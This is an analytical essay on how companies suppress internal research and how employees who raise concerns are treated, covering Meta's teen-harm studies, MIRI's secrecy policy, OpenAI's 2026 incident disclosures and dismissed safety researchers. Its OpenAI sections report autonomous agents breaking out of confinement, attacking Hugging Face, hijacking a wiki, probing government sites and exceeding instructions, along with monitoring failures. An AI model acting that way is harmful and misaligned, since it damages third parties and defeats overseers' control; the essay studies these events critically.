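In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that Meta researchers in sensitive areas needed approval from an assigned lawyer at every stage. He had found that 44% of people who used Meta's virtual reality headsets reported some harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual harassment. He says Meta then removed questions about psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He also says Meta ordered him to erase evidence of sexual demands made to children in Germany.

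The Senate letter similarly claims that researchers could not ask certain questions. They had to avoid anything that might lead teenagers to talk about dieting or body image, and legal staff reportedly wanted to keep the company from gaining "actual knowledge" that young children were using the product. American law on children's privacy places duties on an online service that knows a user is under 13, so a company can benefit legally from not knowing. Polinsky and Shavell's theory predicts this behaviour. Preventing research is also harder to expose than refusing to publish a paper, because there is no finding to leak.

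Meta's spokeswoman Dani Lever called the allegations a "predetermined and false narrative" based on cherry-picked examples and said the company stood by its researchers' work. The Daily Journal reports that a judge in Los Angeles restricted Sattizahn's testimony, and that a federal judge questioned whether research on virtual reality was relevant to a case about social media. Both judges were considering what a jury should hear, and neither settled whether he was telling the truth.

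### What the courts made of the lawyers' advice

Two courts examined advice from Meta's lawyers and reached different conclusions. A client's conversations with a lawyer are normally confidential, but not if the client used the advice to commit a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. The District of Columbia, which is suing Meta, argued that this exception applied to four documents from 2022 and 2023.

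Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court read four Meta documents and agreed with the District of Columbia in October 2025 that they were not privileged. Her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes messages between researchers passing on their lawyers' advice. In two documents, the advice was to remove parts of a study that showed Meta knew about teenagers' vulnerability, because government investigators could use them. The third discussed blocking or redesigning research on teenagers' mental health, and the fourth concerned a presentation on harmful content that researchers planned to give to Meta's executives.

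The last document looks most like suppression, because the executives can change the product. If lawyers weaken what reaches them, the executives may unknowingly make a worse decision, or be able to say later that nobody told them.

Williams found only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds for belief. She wrote that she was not being asked to decide whether Meta had actually engaged in misconduct. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

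In January 2026 a federal judge considered similar accusations in another case and decided that Meta had not tried to destroy evidence by editing its documents. Yuan's *Meta didn't engage in evidence destruction in social media case* (2026) reports that the judge let the company keep some communications confidential provided it handed over complete versions of the documents. EDRM's *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (2026) explains that the judge had read the legal advice privately and found that it was not what the plaintiffs claimed.

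The D.C. Court of Appeals refused to overturn the Washington order in July 2026 because the lower court had made no "clear and indisputable" error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that had supported Meta's appeal. That standard is hard to meet, so the refusal does not amount to an endorsement of the order. The two original rulings are also less contradictory than they look, because a lawyer can water down a report without destroying the earlier draft. Investigators may recover that draft years later, but colleagues who read only the final report will not know what is missing.

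### Project Mercury and the price of internal research

In 2020 Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen on a study called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. School districts suing Meta claim that the company then called off further work and published nothing. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) quotes the districts' court filing, in which one Meta researcher insists that the study did show a causal effect and another worries about behaving like the tobacco industry.

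Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Its spokesman Andy Stone described the study as a pilot which found only that people who already thought Facebook was bad for them felt better without it, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* (2026). This objection is serious because participants know whether they have given up Facebook, so their expectations can affect how they say they feel.

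But a flaw in a pilot is usually a reason to run a better study. In the same year, Hunt Allcott and three other economists published a larger experiment, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, in which people who left Facebook for four weeks reported a small improvement in well-being. The economists could not hide the treatment from participants either, but readers could take that into account. Meta could have published its pilot with the same warning.

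Juries have since heard some of the evidence. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation and the effects on children's mental health, and the penalties came to $375 million. Meta said it would appeal, according to WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports. The settlement is weaker evidence of concealment than the verdict, because companies settle for many reasons, including fear of a larger penalty.

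Other companies could draw the wrong lesson from these cases. The plaintiffs relied heavily on Meta's own studies, and would have had much less to work with if the company had never studied its users. Kate Blocker of the research group Children and Screens has warned that companies may now see such research as a liability, according to JawaPos' *Kekalahan Hukum Meta Ancam Masa Depan Riset AI* (2026). A senior Meta analyst, thinking of what had happened after a famous leak, also told a Tennessee jury that the company should keep its user research internal because outsiders misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. Outsiders can misread a study, but they are less likely to do so if the company publishes all of it than if they see only leaked extracts.

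### Secrecy without a profit motive

Unlike the companies in these disputes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian nonprofit funded by donations, had no product to sell, yet it adopted a stricter rule than any of them. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone deliberately decided to release them, usually because publication would help safety in a specific way.

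Soares gave three reasons. He feared that any real progress MIRI made in understanding the basic principles of intelligent systems might also help people build dangerous ones. He did not want researchers to censor their own thoughts by asking at every step whether an idea would be safe to publish. Writing papers for outsiders also took time the researchers could spend on research.

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI until 2017, described how secrecy affected staff. She wrote that managers told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because somebody with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to go to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Although such a policy is meant to let people think freely, it can stop them from developing ideas together. It also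 gives the executive a great deal of power, since nobody else knows enough to disagree.

Taylor had left before Soares announced the policy, so her account covers the period when MIRI was becoming more secretive, not the years after. Her post received hundreds of comments, and people from the same social circle disagreed about how typical her experience had been and how responsible MIRI was for it. Some thought secrecy was reasonable for researchers who sincerely believed that the wrong idea could be catastrophic.

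In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research begun in 2017 had largely failed and that MIRI would look for other approaches. Outsiders could not learn much from the failure because they had never seen most of the work. They also could not tell whether the secrecy had prevented anything dangerous from spreading.

MIRI's example shows that fear of misuse can lead an organisation to keep research secret even when it has no shareholders. MIRI may still have acted partly out of self-interest, since a charity also has a reputation to protect and secrecy shields its research from donors' criticism. But it announced its rule in advance and applied it to good and bad results alike. Reviewers at Google, OpenAI and Meta are accused of approving flattering findings and blocking the others, which misleads readers more than withholding findings regardless of what they show.

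### When OpenAI disclosed its incidents in 2026

AI companies also have to decide when to disclose what their systems have done. Judging a delay fairly requires knowing when the company discovered the incident, when it told whoever was affected and when it told the public. The company may need to delay public disclosure while the victim repairs a weakness, but it has hardly any excuse for not telling the victim promptly.

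OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked the AI company Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and it published a technical report on 26 August.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, who help whistleblowers, complain that OpenAI disclosed its role only after Hugging Face had spoken. This is true, but if the dates are right, OpenAI did not yet know about its role on 16 July. The delay would then be stronger evidence of poor monitoring than of concealment. They also write that OpenAI had earlier caught the agents breaking out of confinement to work together. A company that had followed up on such a warning might have discovered the attack sooner.

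The other incidents became public in September. On 4 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki. On 23 September, The New York Times reported on an incident involving a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. By 25 September, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had also probed American government websites over the summer.

Koch writes that OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it, citing the Reuters report on the wiki. If so, this is a stronger case of suppression than the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI already knew about the incident. Koch does not say when OpenAI discovered the wiki or Medicare incidents, or when it told the owners of the two sites. If it told them promptly, its silence towards everyone else would be easier to defend.

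Sam Altman responded to criticism of the delays by saying, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked," but set no deadline for doing better. Pat Ryan, a member of Congress, accused the company of "refusing to tell" legislators who had asked about other incidents. Their questions were harder to put off than a journalist's because Congress can write disclosure rules and needs to know how often these incidents happen.

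## How often researchers stay silent, and what happens to those who speak

Some of the AI incidents of 2026 became public only because journalists or investigators looked for them. How many findings stay hidden depends partly on how often employees keep quiet. Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of how often this happens at frontier AI companies. Researchers have better figures for university scientists, office workers and people known for reporting their employers.

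### What AI staff say about reporting

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, interviewed current and former staff of frontier AI companies. In 2025, while campaigning for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, it said that many interviewees did not know, understand or trust their employer's internal reporting system, and that one felt uncomfortable even asking about it.

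*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes three AI employees. One expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another thought an anonymous tip to a journalist might work best for an urgent concern, but would have preferred a more structured channel. The third knew of no government channel and believed using one would have broken a confidentiality agreement.

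Wilson and colleagues credit these remarks to an anonymous survey, whereas the Initiative credited the one about subtle consequences to its interviews. The two sources may therefore describe the same people, and neither gives the number who took part. An organisation that helps whistleblowers is also likely to hear from the most worried staff. Still, the remark suggests a problem for lawmakers, because a dismissal is much easier to prove than a manager becoming less friendly or giving the interesting project to someone else.

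In June 2025 Wilson and colleagues said fuller survey results would follow within months. A year later the Initiative (AIWI) was still recruiting for a survey it had designed with Coventry University, and it appears to have published no results by early October 2026. Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can take part. The questions cover whether they know of concerns someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels staff would use.

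AIWI has to protect the survey's respondents while keeping impostors out. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and some questions test trivia only an insider should know. AIWI promises not to collect metadata (information about how and when someone used the survey), but it also lists "metadata on survey completion" among its checks for fake answers. Employees who are worried about being identified may notice this contradiction and decide not to take part. AIWI also says it will not compare companies, so its report is unlikely to show at which companies silence is most common.

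*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives further reasons why AI staff might not be candid with outsiders. They may worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Experiments also suggest that groups behave more dishonestly when their members share a reward, which at an AI company could be a successful launch or a higher valuation. The Information reports that OpenAI has introduced a new whistleblower policy, following similar steps by Anthropic, so staff may be better informed now than at the time of the Initiative's interviews.

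More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including senior researchers, signed a joint letter in July 2026, which Fortune (2026) presents as a sign of growing concern about the technology. The letter shows that many employees will speak up when many others do too. But a general warning need not reveal anything confidential, so the letter is weak evidence of how many would report a failed test on a model their own team was about to launch.

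*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) gives percentages for software workers in general. Of 123 people who knew of ethical issues in their software, 61% felt that others valued their opinions on them. A quarter said they could rarely or never intervene, and 19% rarely or never shared their views with more senior colleagues. However, 82% said they were comfortable discussing ethical issues in the survey, and people who were not comfortable would have been less likely to take part.

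Furney's *Workers ‘staying silent’ over harmful AI errors for fear of retaliation* describes a much larger survey, of 2,400 UK executives and employees. They work for companies that use AI, so they could not see a danger in an unreleased model.

### Delayed results in university science

In 1997, David Blumenthal and colleagues published a survey of life scientists at the 50 American universities that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health. They wrote to 3,394 scientists, and 2,167 replied. About 20% of respondents said that publication of their results had been delayed by more than six months at least once in the previous three years.

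Such a delay can have a good reason, like filing a patent first. But *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* found that 28% of those who reported a delay said it was meant to slow the spread of "undesired results". Blumenthal's team intended this category to include both pressure from sponsors and self-censorship.

These figures mean that between 5% and 6% of the scientists who replied had been involved in delaying an unwelcome result. A third of the scientists did not reply. If none of them had been involved in such a delay, the share for the whole group would be about 3.5%, and if they had been involved twice as often as those who replied, it would be about 7.5%.

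The percentages depend heavily on the question asked. In the same survey, 9% had refused to share results or materials with other university scientists, according to Krimsky (2018). *Codifying Collegiality* notes that in 2000, 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists reported withholding data. Withholding data is a broader category than refusing a request, so the higher figures do not show a sudden rise in secrecy. HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research* reports that those who withheld data were more likely to have links with industry beyond funding.

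People also seem to notice others' secrecy more than their own. In the 2003 survey *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists*, 23% of the 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows said another scientist had refused them information or materials connected with published work, but only 8% said they had refused anyone else. Some respondents may have been too embarrassed to admit refusing. The gap could also arise because junior researchers mostly ask established scientists for data and receive few requests themselves.

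Researchers can also work on a study that someone else suppresses. In *The natural history of conducting and reporting clinical trials*, 33 researchers said in interviews that they had never decided against publishing a trial, but three of them had worked on company-funded trials that were never published. One of those trials had a negative result and was stopped early for safety reasons. A survey of AI staff would therefore need to ask both what they chose to do and what happened to the findings they worked on.

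*He who pays the piper calls the tune* asked authors of health trials about seven specific kinds of pressure from funders, such as delaying a result until after an election or trying to discredit members of the research team. Respondents therefore did not have to decide for themselves what counts as suppression. According to *Pandora's Box*, 104 authors replied, half of those approached. But all of them had published the trial in question, so the survey could not detect trials that funders had kept entirely unpublished.

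### Silence in ordinary workplaces

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time business degrees. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise something important with a superior, and only about half were generally comfortable speaking up.

The 85% includes everyone who had ever kept quiet, however rarely, about anything from a lazy colleague to unequal pay. Only 20% mentioned an ethical or fairness issue. The researchers told students what the study was about when recruiting them, so those with a relevant experience may have been more willing to volunteer.

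The reasons they gave are more useful. Most people gave more than one.

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 employees |
|---|---|
| Lack of experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| An organisation closed to criticism from below | 30% |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
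| Worry about harming someone else | 20% |
| An unsupportive supervisor | 20% |

More people feared a bad reputation than feared losing a job or a promotion. The AI employee who expected subtle consequences had a similar concern. Milliken and colleagues explain how the first can lead to the second. Someone known as a complainer loses colleagues' trust and cooperation, then finds it harder to do good work, and eventually has a weaker case for promotion. This can happen without the employer doing anything a court would recognise as retaliation.

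One employee of a nonprofit said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything". Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Each may have been waiting for somebody else to speak up, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Some had also learned to keep quiet after seeing what happened to a colleague who complained.

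NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites similar evidence from other companies. In an Industry Week survey of 845 line managers, only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. The survey measured the general atmosphere at work, so it doesn't show how many people withheld a particular finding.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what happens after people speak out. Its cases are a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The researchers spent between an hour and a half and three hours on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58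 details.

Many results are ranges because some details were missing. The lower figure is the result if every unclear case was a "no", and the higher figure is the result if every unclear case was a "yes".

| What followed | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to the whistleblower's career | 43–57% |
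| Little or no effect on the career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to the career | 17–30% |

With only 30 cases, chance alone could make these figures quite inaccurate. Even if the sample were unbiased, the true rate of retaliation could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive. At least a third seemed to hold a grudge and 27% hoped for some financial benefit, so many had more than one motive. Whistleblowers have a reason to present themselves as principled, and Beri and Baker tried to allow for this by comparing different people's accounts and leaving a detail blank when they were unsure. But moral motives do not explain why these people spoke and their colleagues did not, because the colleagues may have had consciences too.

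Only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them, so the small role of money is not evidence that rewards don't work. Beri and Baker found that fear of retaliation discouraged people in at least 43% of cases, social pressure in at least 47%, and doubt that anyone would act on the report in at least 40%. The true figures could be much higher, because the sources often did not mention what had made a whistleblower hesitate.

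Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, and half went straight to an outsider. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. According to records from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, about three-quarters of whistleblower award recipients had first raised their concerns internally. The share may be lower among the 30 partly because a fifth of their cases involved intelligence agencies.

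Only four people, or 13%, tried to remain anonymous. Two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later identified. The share among all whistleblowers is almost certainly higher, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, because a person whose name nobody knows is less likely to become famous. They also think stress may have stopped some people from planning carefully.

AI researchers differ from this group, in which the average whistleblower was 45 and most worked for organisations with more than 10,000 employees. A younger researcher at a smaller company may be easier to identify but may also find another job more easily.

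### Fraud and drug-company cases

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales identified who had exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees had exposed about 17% of them. Among employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

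Dyck and his co-authors found a higher rate of retaliation than Beri and Baker did, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Dyck's team counted changed responsibilities as retaliation, and they could not include employees who had hidden their identity from the public and probably suffered less.

In the same study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. Health care companies receive a lot of public money, and the US False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. These rewards may explain the difference by making employees more willing to report fraud, although fraud in health care may also be easier for them to notice.

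Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) interviewed 26 people who had brought whistleblower lawsuits against drug companies. Beri and Baker report that half had stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks or insomnia. Their three most common motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though the law offered them 15% to 25% of the money recovered. Because all 26 had sued, the study cannot show how much stress an ordinary internal complaint causes.

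Researchers are rare in some of these datasets. *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals* examined 41 complaints in which 55 whistleblowers accused companies of promoting drugs for unapproved uses. Of the whistleblowers, 71% were sales representatives, 20% were sales or accounting managers, and 9% were doctors who did not work for the company. This mix is natural in cases about marketing, but it makes the cases a poor guide to what happens when a company's own scientist reports a bad result.

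In *What Can We Learn from Medical Whistleblowers?*, Lenzer (2005) describes a researcher at a large drug company who contacted her about its practices. The researcher feared "career ruin" and would talk only if she concealed their identity, so a list of well-known whistleblowers would leave this person out.

### Who is missing, and which figures hold up

Publicity can make retaliation seem much more common than it is. Suppose that 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and their employers punish 200 of them. Dismissals and lawsuits attract attention, so 6% of the punished employees might become well known, compared with 1% of the others. That makes 12 well-known people who suffered retaliation and 8 who did not. Anyone who studied only those 20 would conclude that retaliation follows 60% of reports, when the true figure is 20%.

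The sample could also understate retaliation, because some employees give up after a threat and never become known, and some may not realise that a lost promotion was a punishment. Beri and Baker's sample was also limited to people whose reports had an effect, and most reports probably have none. In its 2024 financial year, the SEC received nearly 25,000 tips and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. Many of those tips were unhelpful and an award can take years, but the experiences of those 47 would be weak evidence of what happened to everyone else.

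The retaliation figures therefore can't serve as the value of q, the chance that an AI employee who reports a danger will face retaliation. But they do show that employers sometimes punish experienced, well-educated staff for reports that turn out to matter.

Blumenthal's figure of 5% to 6% is more reliable as a minimum for the university scientists he surveyed, because few would falsely admit to delaying an unwelcome result. It does not carry over to AI companies, where a manager usually decides whether to publish. The 85% from Milliken and colleagues comes from 40 volunteers, so it is not a reliable estimate for employees in general, but the volunteers' reasons for silence are plausible and resemble what the few AI employees said.

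Both the SEC's records and the cases of famous whistleblowers include people who reported a problem internally before they reported it externally. Companies that fix a problem after an internal report rarely appear in either source, so these cases do not show that internal reporting usually fails.

Measuring silence requires a way to find problems that nobody reported. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found one in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023). The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, and its former clients came under closer scrutiny whether or not they had done anything wrong. More old frauds came to light at those companies than at others. The economists used the difference to estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times.

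Something similar may be possible in AI. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, journalists and outside investigators looked more closely at OpenAI, and further incidents soon became public. A researcher could compare what emerged with what the company had already disclosed. The comparison would be crude, because there were few incidents and one company received most of the attention, but it would not depend on anyone's willingness to answer a survey.

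## AI staff who warned, resigned or were dismissed

Surveys reveal little about what happens inside an AI company after someone raises a concern. Individual cases are better evidence, but they are not a representative sample. Journalists follow OpenAI more closely than its rivals, so the large number of known cases there does not prove that it treats critics worse.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the Right to Warn letter

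In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Both had worked on its superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that the company had investigated internally, but that it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked.

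Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI needed to better protect its model weights and research secrets from spies, especially Chinese ones. After a major security incident he shared the memo with the board, and human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. Before dismissing him, the company questioned him about his views on safety and about the superalignment team's "loyalty".

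In the same interview, he said the supposed leak was a document about safety planning, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything he thought sensitive. By his account, OpenAI told him that it was dismissing him, instead of giving him a warning, because of the memo. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his departure.

Proof that Aschenbrenner broke a rule would not settle whether OpenAI retaliated against him, because a company can enforce a genuine rule against an employee who has annoyed its managers and overlook the same breach by someone else.

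Loyalty was a sensitive subject at OpenAI in early 2024. When the board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo and superalignment co-lead Jan Leike appear not to have signed it. All three had left by the middle of May 2024. But Kokotajlo and Leike resigned, and Leike complained instead that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was short of computing power.

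In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. Six of them signed anonymously. They disclosed no particular danger and instead asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies should not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away pay that people have already earned.
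- Staff should have an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent body.
- Companies should let staff criticise them openly as long as trade secrets stay protected.
- Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last principle is the most contentious, because the employee would have to judge when the other channels had failed, and nobody can take back a secret once it is public. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one existed, but argued that without one, staff might have only the public left to tell.

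### Warnings and resignations in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed the vice-president in charge of its product policy. The Wall Street Journal reported a month later that she had opposed the launch of an "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she said was absolutely false. The company also said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Her case involved no leak, since Altman had announced the plan the previous autumn. Neither side has published evidence that would let outsiders decide between their accounts.

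Two researchers resigned publicly the following month. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, posted a letter to colleagues on 9 February warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but did not say exactly why he was leaving. Two days later Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and explained why in The New York Times. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that she objected to the company's advertising strategy and feared that ChatGPT could manipulate its users.

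Hitzig criticised a known business plan and gave reasons, so readers could argue with her. Sharma's letter was harder to interpret because it did not make clear whether he was troubled by something specific at Anthropic or by the state of the world. A confidentiality agreement can make a resignation even harder to interpret by stopping people from giving the details that would make a warning useful.

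Two OpenAI employees raised concerns internally, as companies usually recommend. Months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a congressional letter that relays this account from The New York Times.

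OpenAI later built new monitors, and said in October that they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the Hugging Face attack. The result supports the two employees' view that better monitoring mattered, although an attack is easier to catch once you know what it looked like. In August, OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Congress without mentioning the employees' warnings. If the account is right, the warnings reached people with the power to act, who decided that the schedule mattered more.

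The largest collective warning was the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, which staff of several AI companies signed after the attack. They asked the American government to slow, or "pace", the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could keep up. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, coined this use of "pace". She counted 1,386 signatures and guessed that they represented 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier AI companies. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed, feared the consequences or never seen the letter.

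A METR report on how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face prompted Jacob Coxon to resign from Anthropic in September, days after its publication. He described reading it as "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment", according to the Hindustan Times. When he resigned, he warned publicly that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then endorsed the idea of pacing.

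Coxon's warning was about what researchers believe and did not depend on a secret test result, so it was easy to repeat but hard to check. The order of events suggests that he helped change what the two executives said in public, though the attack, METR's report and the July letter had already put them under pressure. METR's part also shows that a safety-relevant finding about one company can prompt somebody at another to speak.

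David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He called the company's culture "broken" and argued that AI developers should work to safety standards like those of nuclear power plants. WBHP's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) summarises his argument that the industry is unfit to build minds more intelligent than people because its safety controls repeatedly fail. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and pointed to its pause in training as proof of caution. Robinson could cite the same pause, because the company had paused only after its agents had again exceeded their instructions.

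### How OpenAI came to dismiss three safety researchers

Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had led the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability before they joined the company, and Wang was a co-author.

The events that led to the dismissals began in the summer of 2026, when workers at several AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this change. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, the one he says OpenAI allowed him to share with Greenblatt.

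Korbak came into contact with Greenblatt through the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI let METR conduct a limited inquiry and made Korbak its technical point of contact. METR then hired Greenblatt on contract to help interpret the agents' logs. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. He and Greenblatt communicated through OpenAI's Slack and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically.

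On 1 September, The Information published its story about Astra's design. Greenblatt had been campaigning against such designs and talking to two OpenAI employees who shared his concerns, so the suspicion of him is understandable, but it is not evidence that he was the source. Many people at OpenAI must have known about the architecture, and any of them could have spoken to a reporter.

Within weeks OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and some other employees. It asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week after the phone checks, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

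Greenblatt, who now works for METR, denies passing confidential information to The Information and told the Journal that he never shares such material with reporters. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* reports that he also denies receiving any sensitive information from Korbak or Balesni.

Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. According to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, which relays a TechCrunch report, she originally needed this access for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier, but the department did not. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake in a phone app, told the executive soon afterwards and shared the contents with nobody. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang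 did wrong.

### The researchers' letter and OpenAI's reply

The three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees in the second week of October. They denied leaking to The Information and said they had coordinated with board members and senior executives when dealing with outsiders. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes them as saying they had "acted in line with OpenAI's mission and within the working norms of the time".

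The last phrase leaves open the possibility that OpenAI's written rules were stricter than its usual practice. In many workplaces people routinely use an unapproved messaging app, and nobody objects until something goes wrong. If that happened at OpenAI, the company could be right that the researchers broke a policy, even if everyone had treated their conduct as normal, as the researchers say.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces. They said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", which they did not describe. They also said they were deeply sad about the outcome and had championed the researchers'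 voices.

OpenAI told NPR that the three dismissed employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR report carried by KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). If there is evidence of a further breach, OpenAI may have a strong case that outsiders have not seen. Mishandling information is also a broader charge than leaking it to the press, so the company could justify the dismissals without proving that anyone helped The Information.

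The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, to preserve the monitorability of its models and to let its staff talk openly with other safety researchers. A research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed. But Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it. Its later conduct towards evaluators and critics will be better evidence of whether it did.

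Korbak, Balesni and Wang say that OpenAI punished them for internal criticism and for outside contacts that were part of their jobs. Commentators often call them whistleblowers, which can confuse the argument. Someone who leaks a secret to expose a danger may admit breaking a rule and claim that the public interest justified it, but the three make no such claim because they say they disclosed nothing confidential.

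### How to tell retaliation from rule enforcement

By 1 October, before either side had said much, Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) had quoted a campaigner accusing Altman of firing "the very people hired to keep us safe". Most outsiders who commented in the following days also believed the researchers. OpenAI's history with exit agreements makes their suspicion reasonable, but it cannot show what happened in this case.

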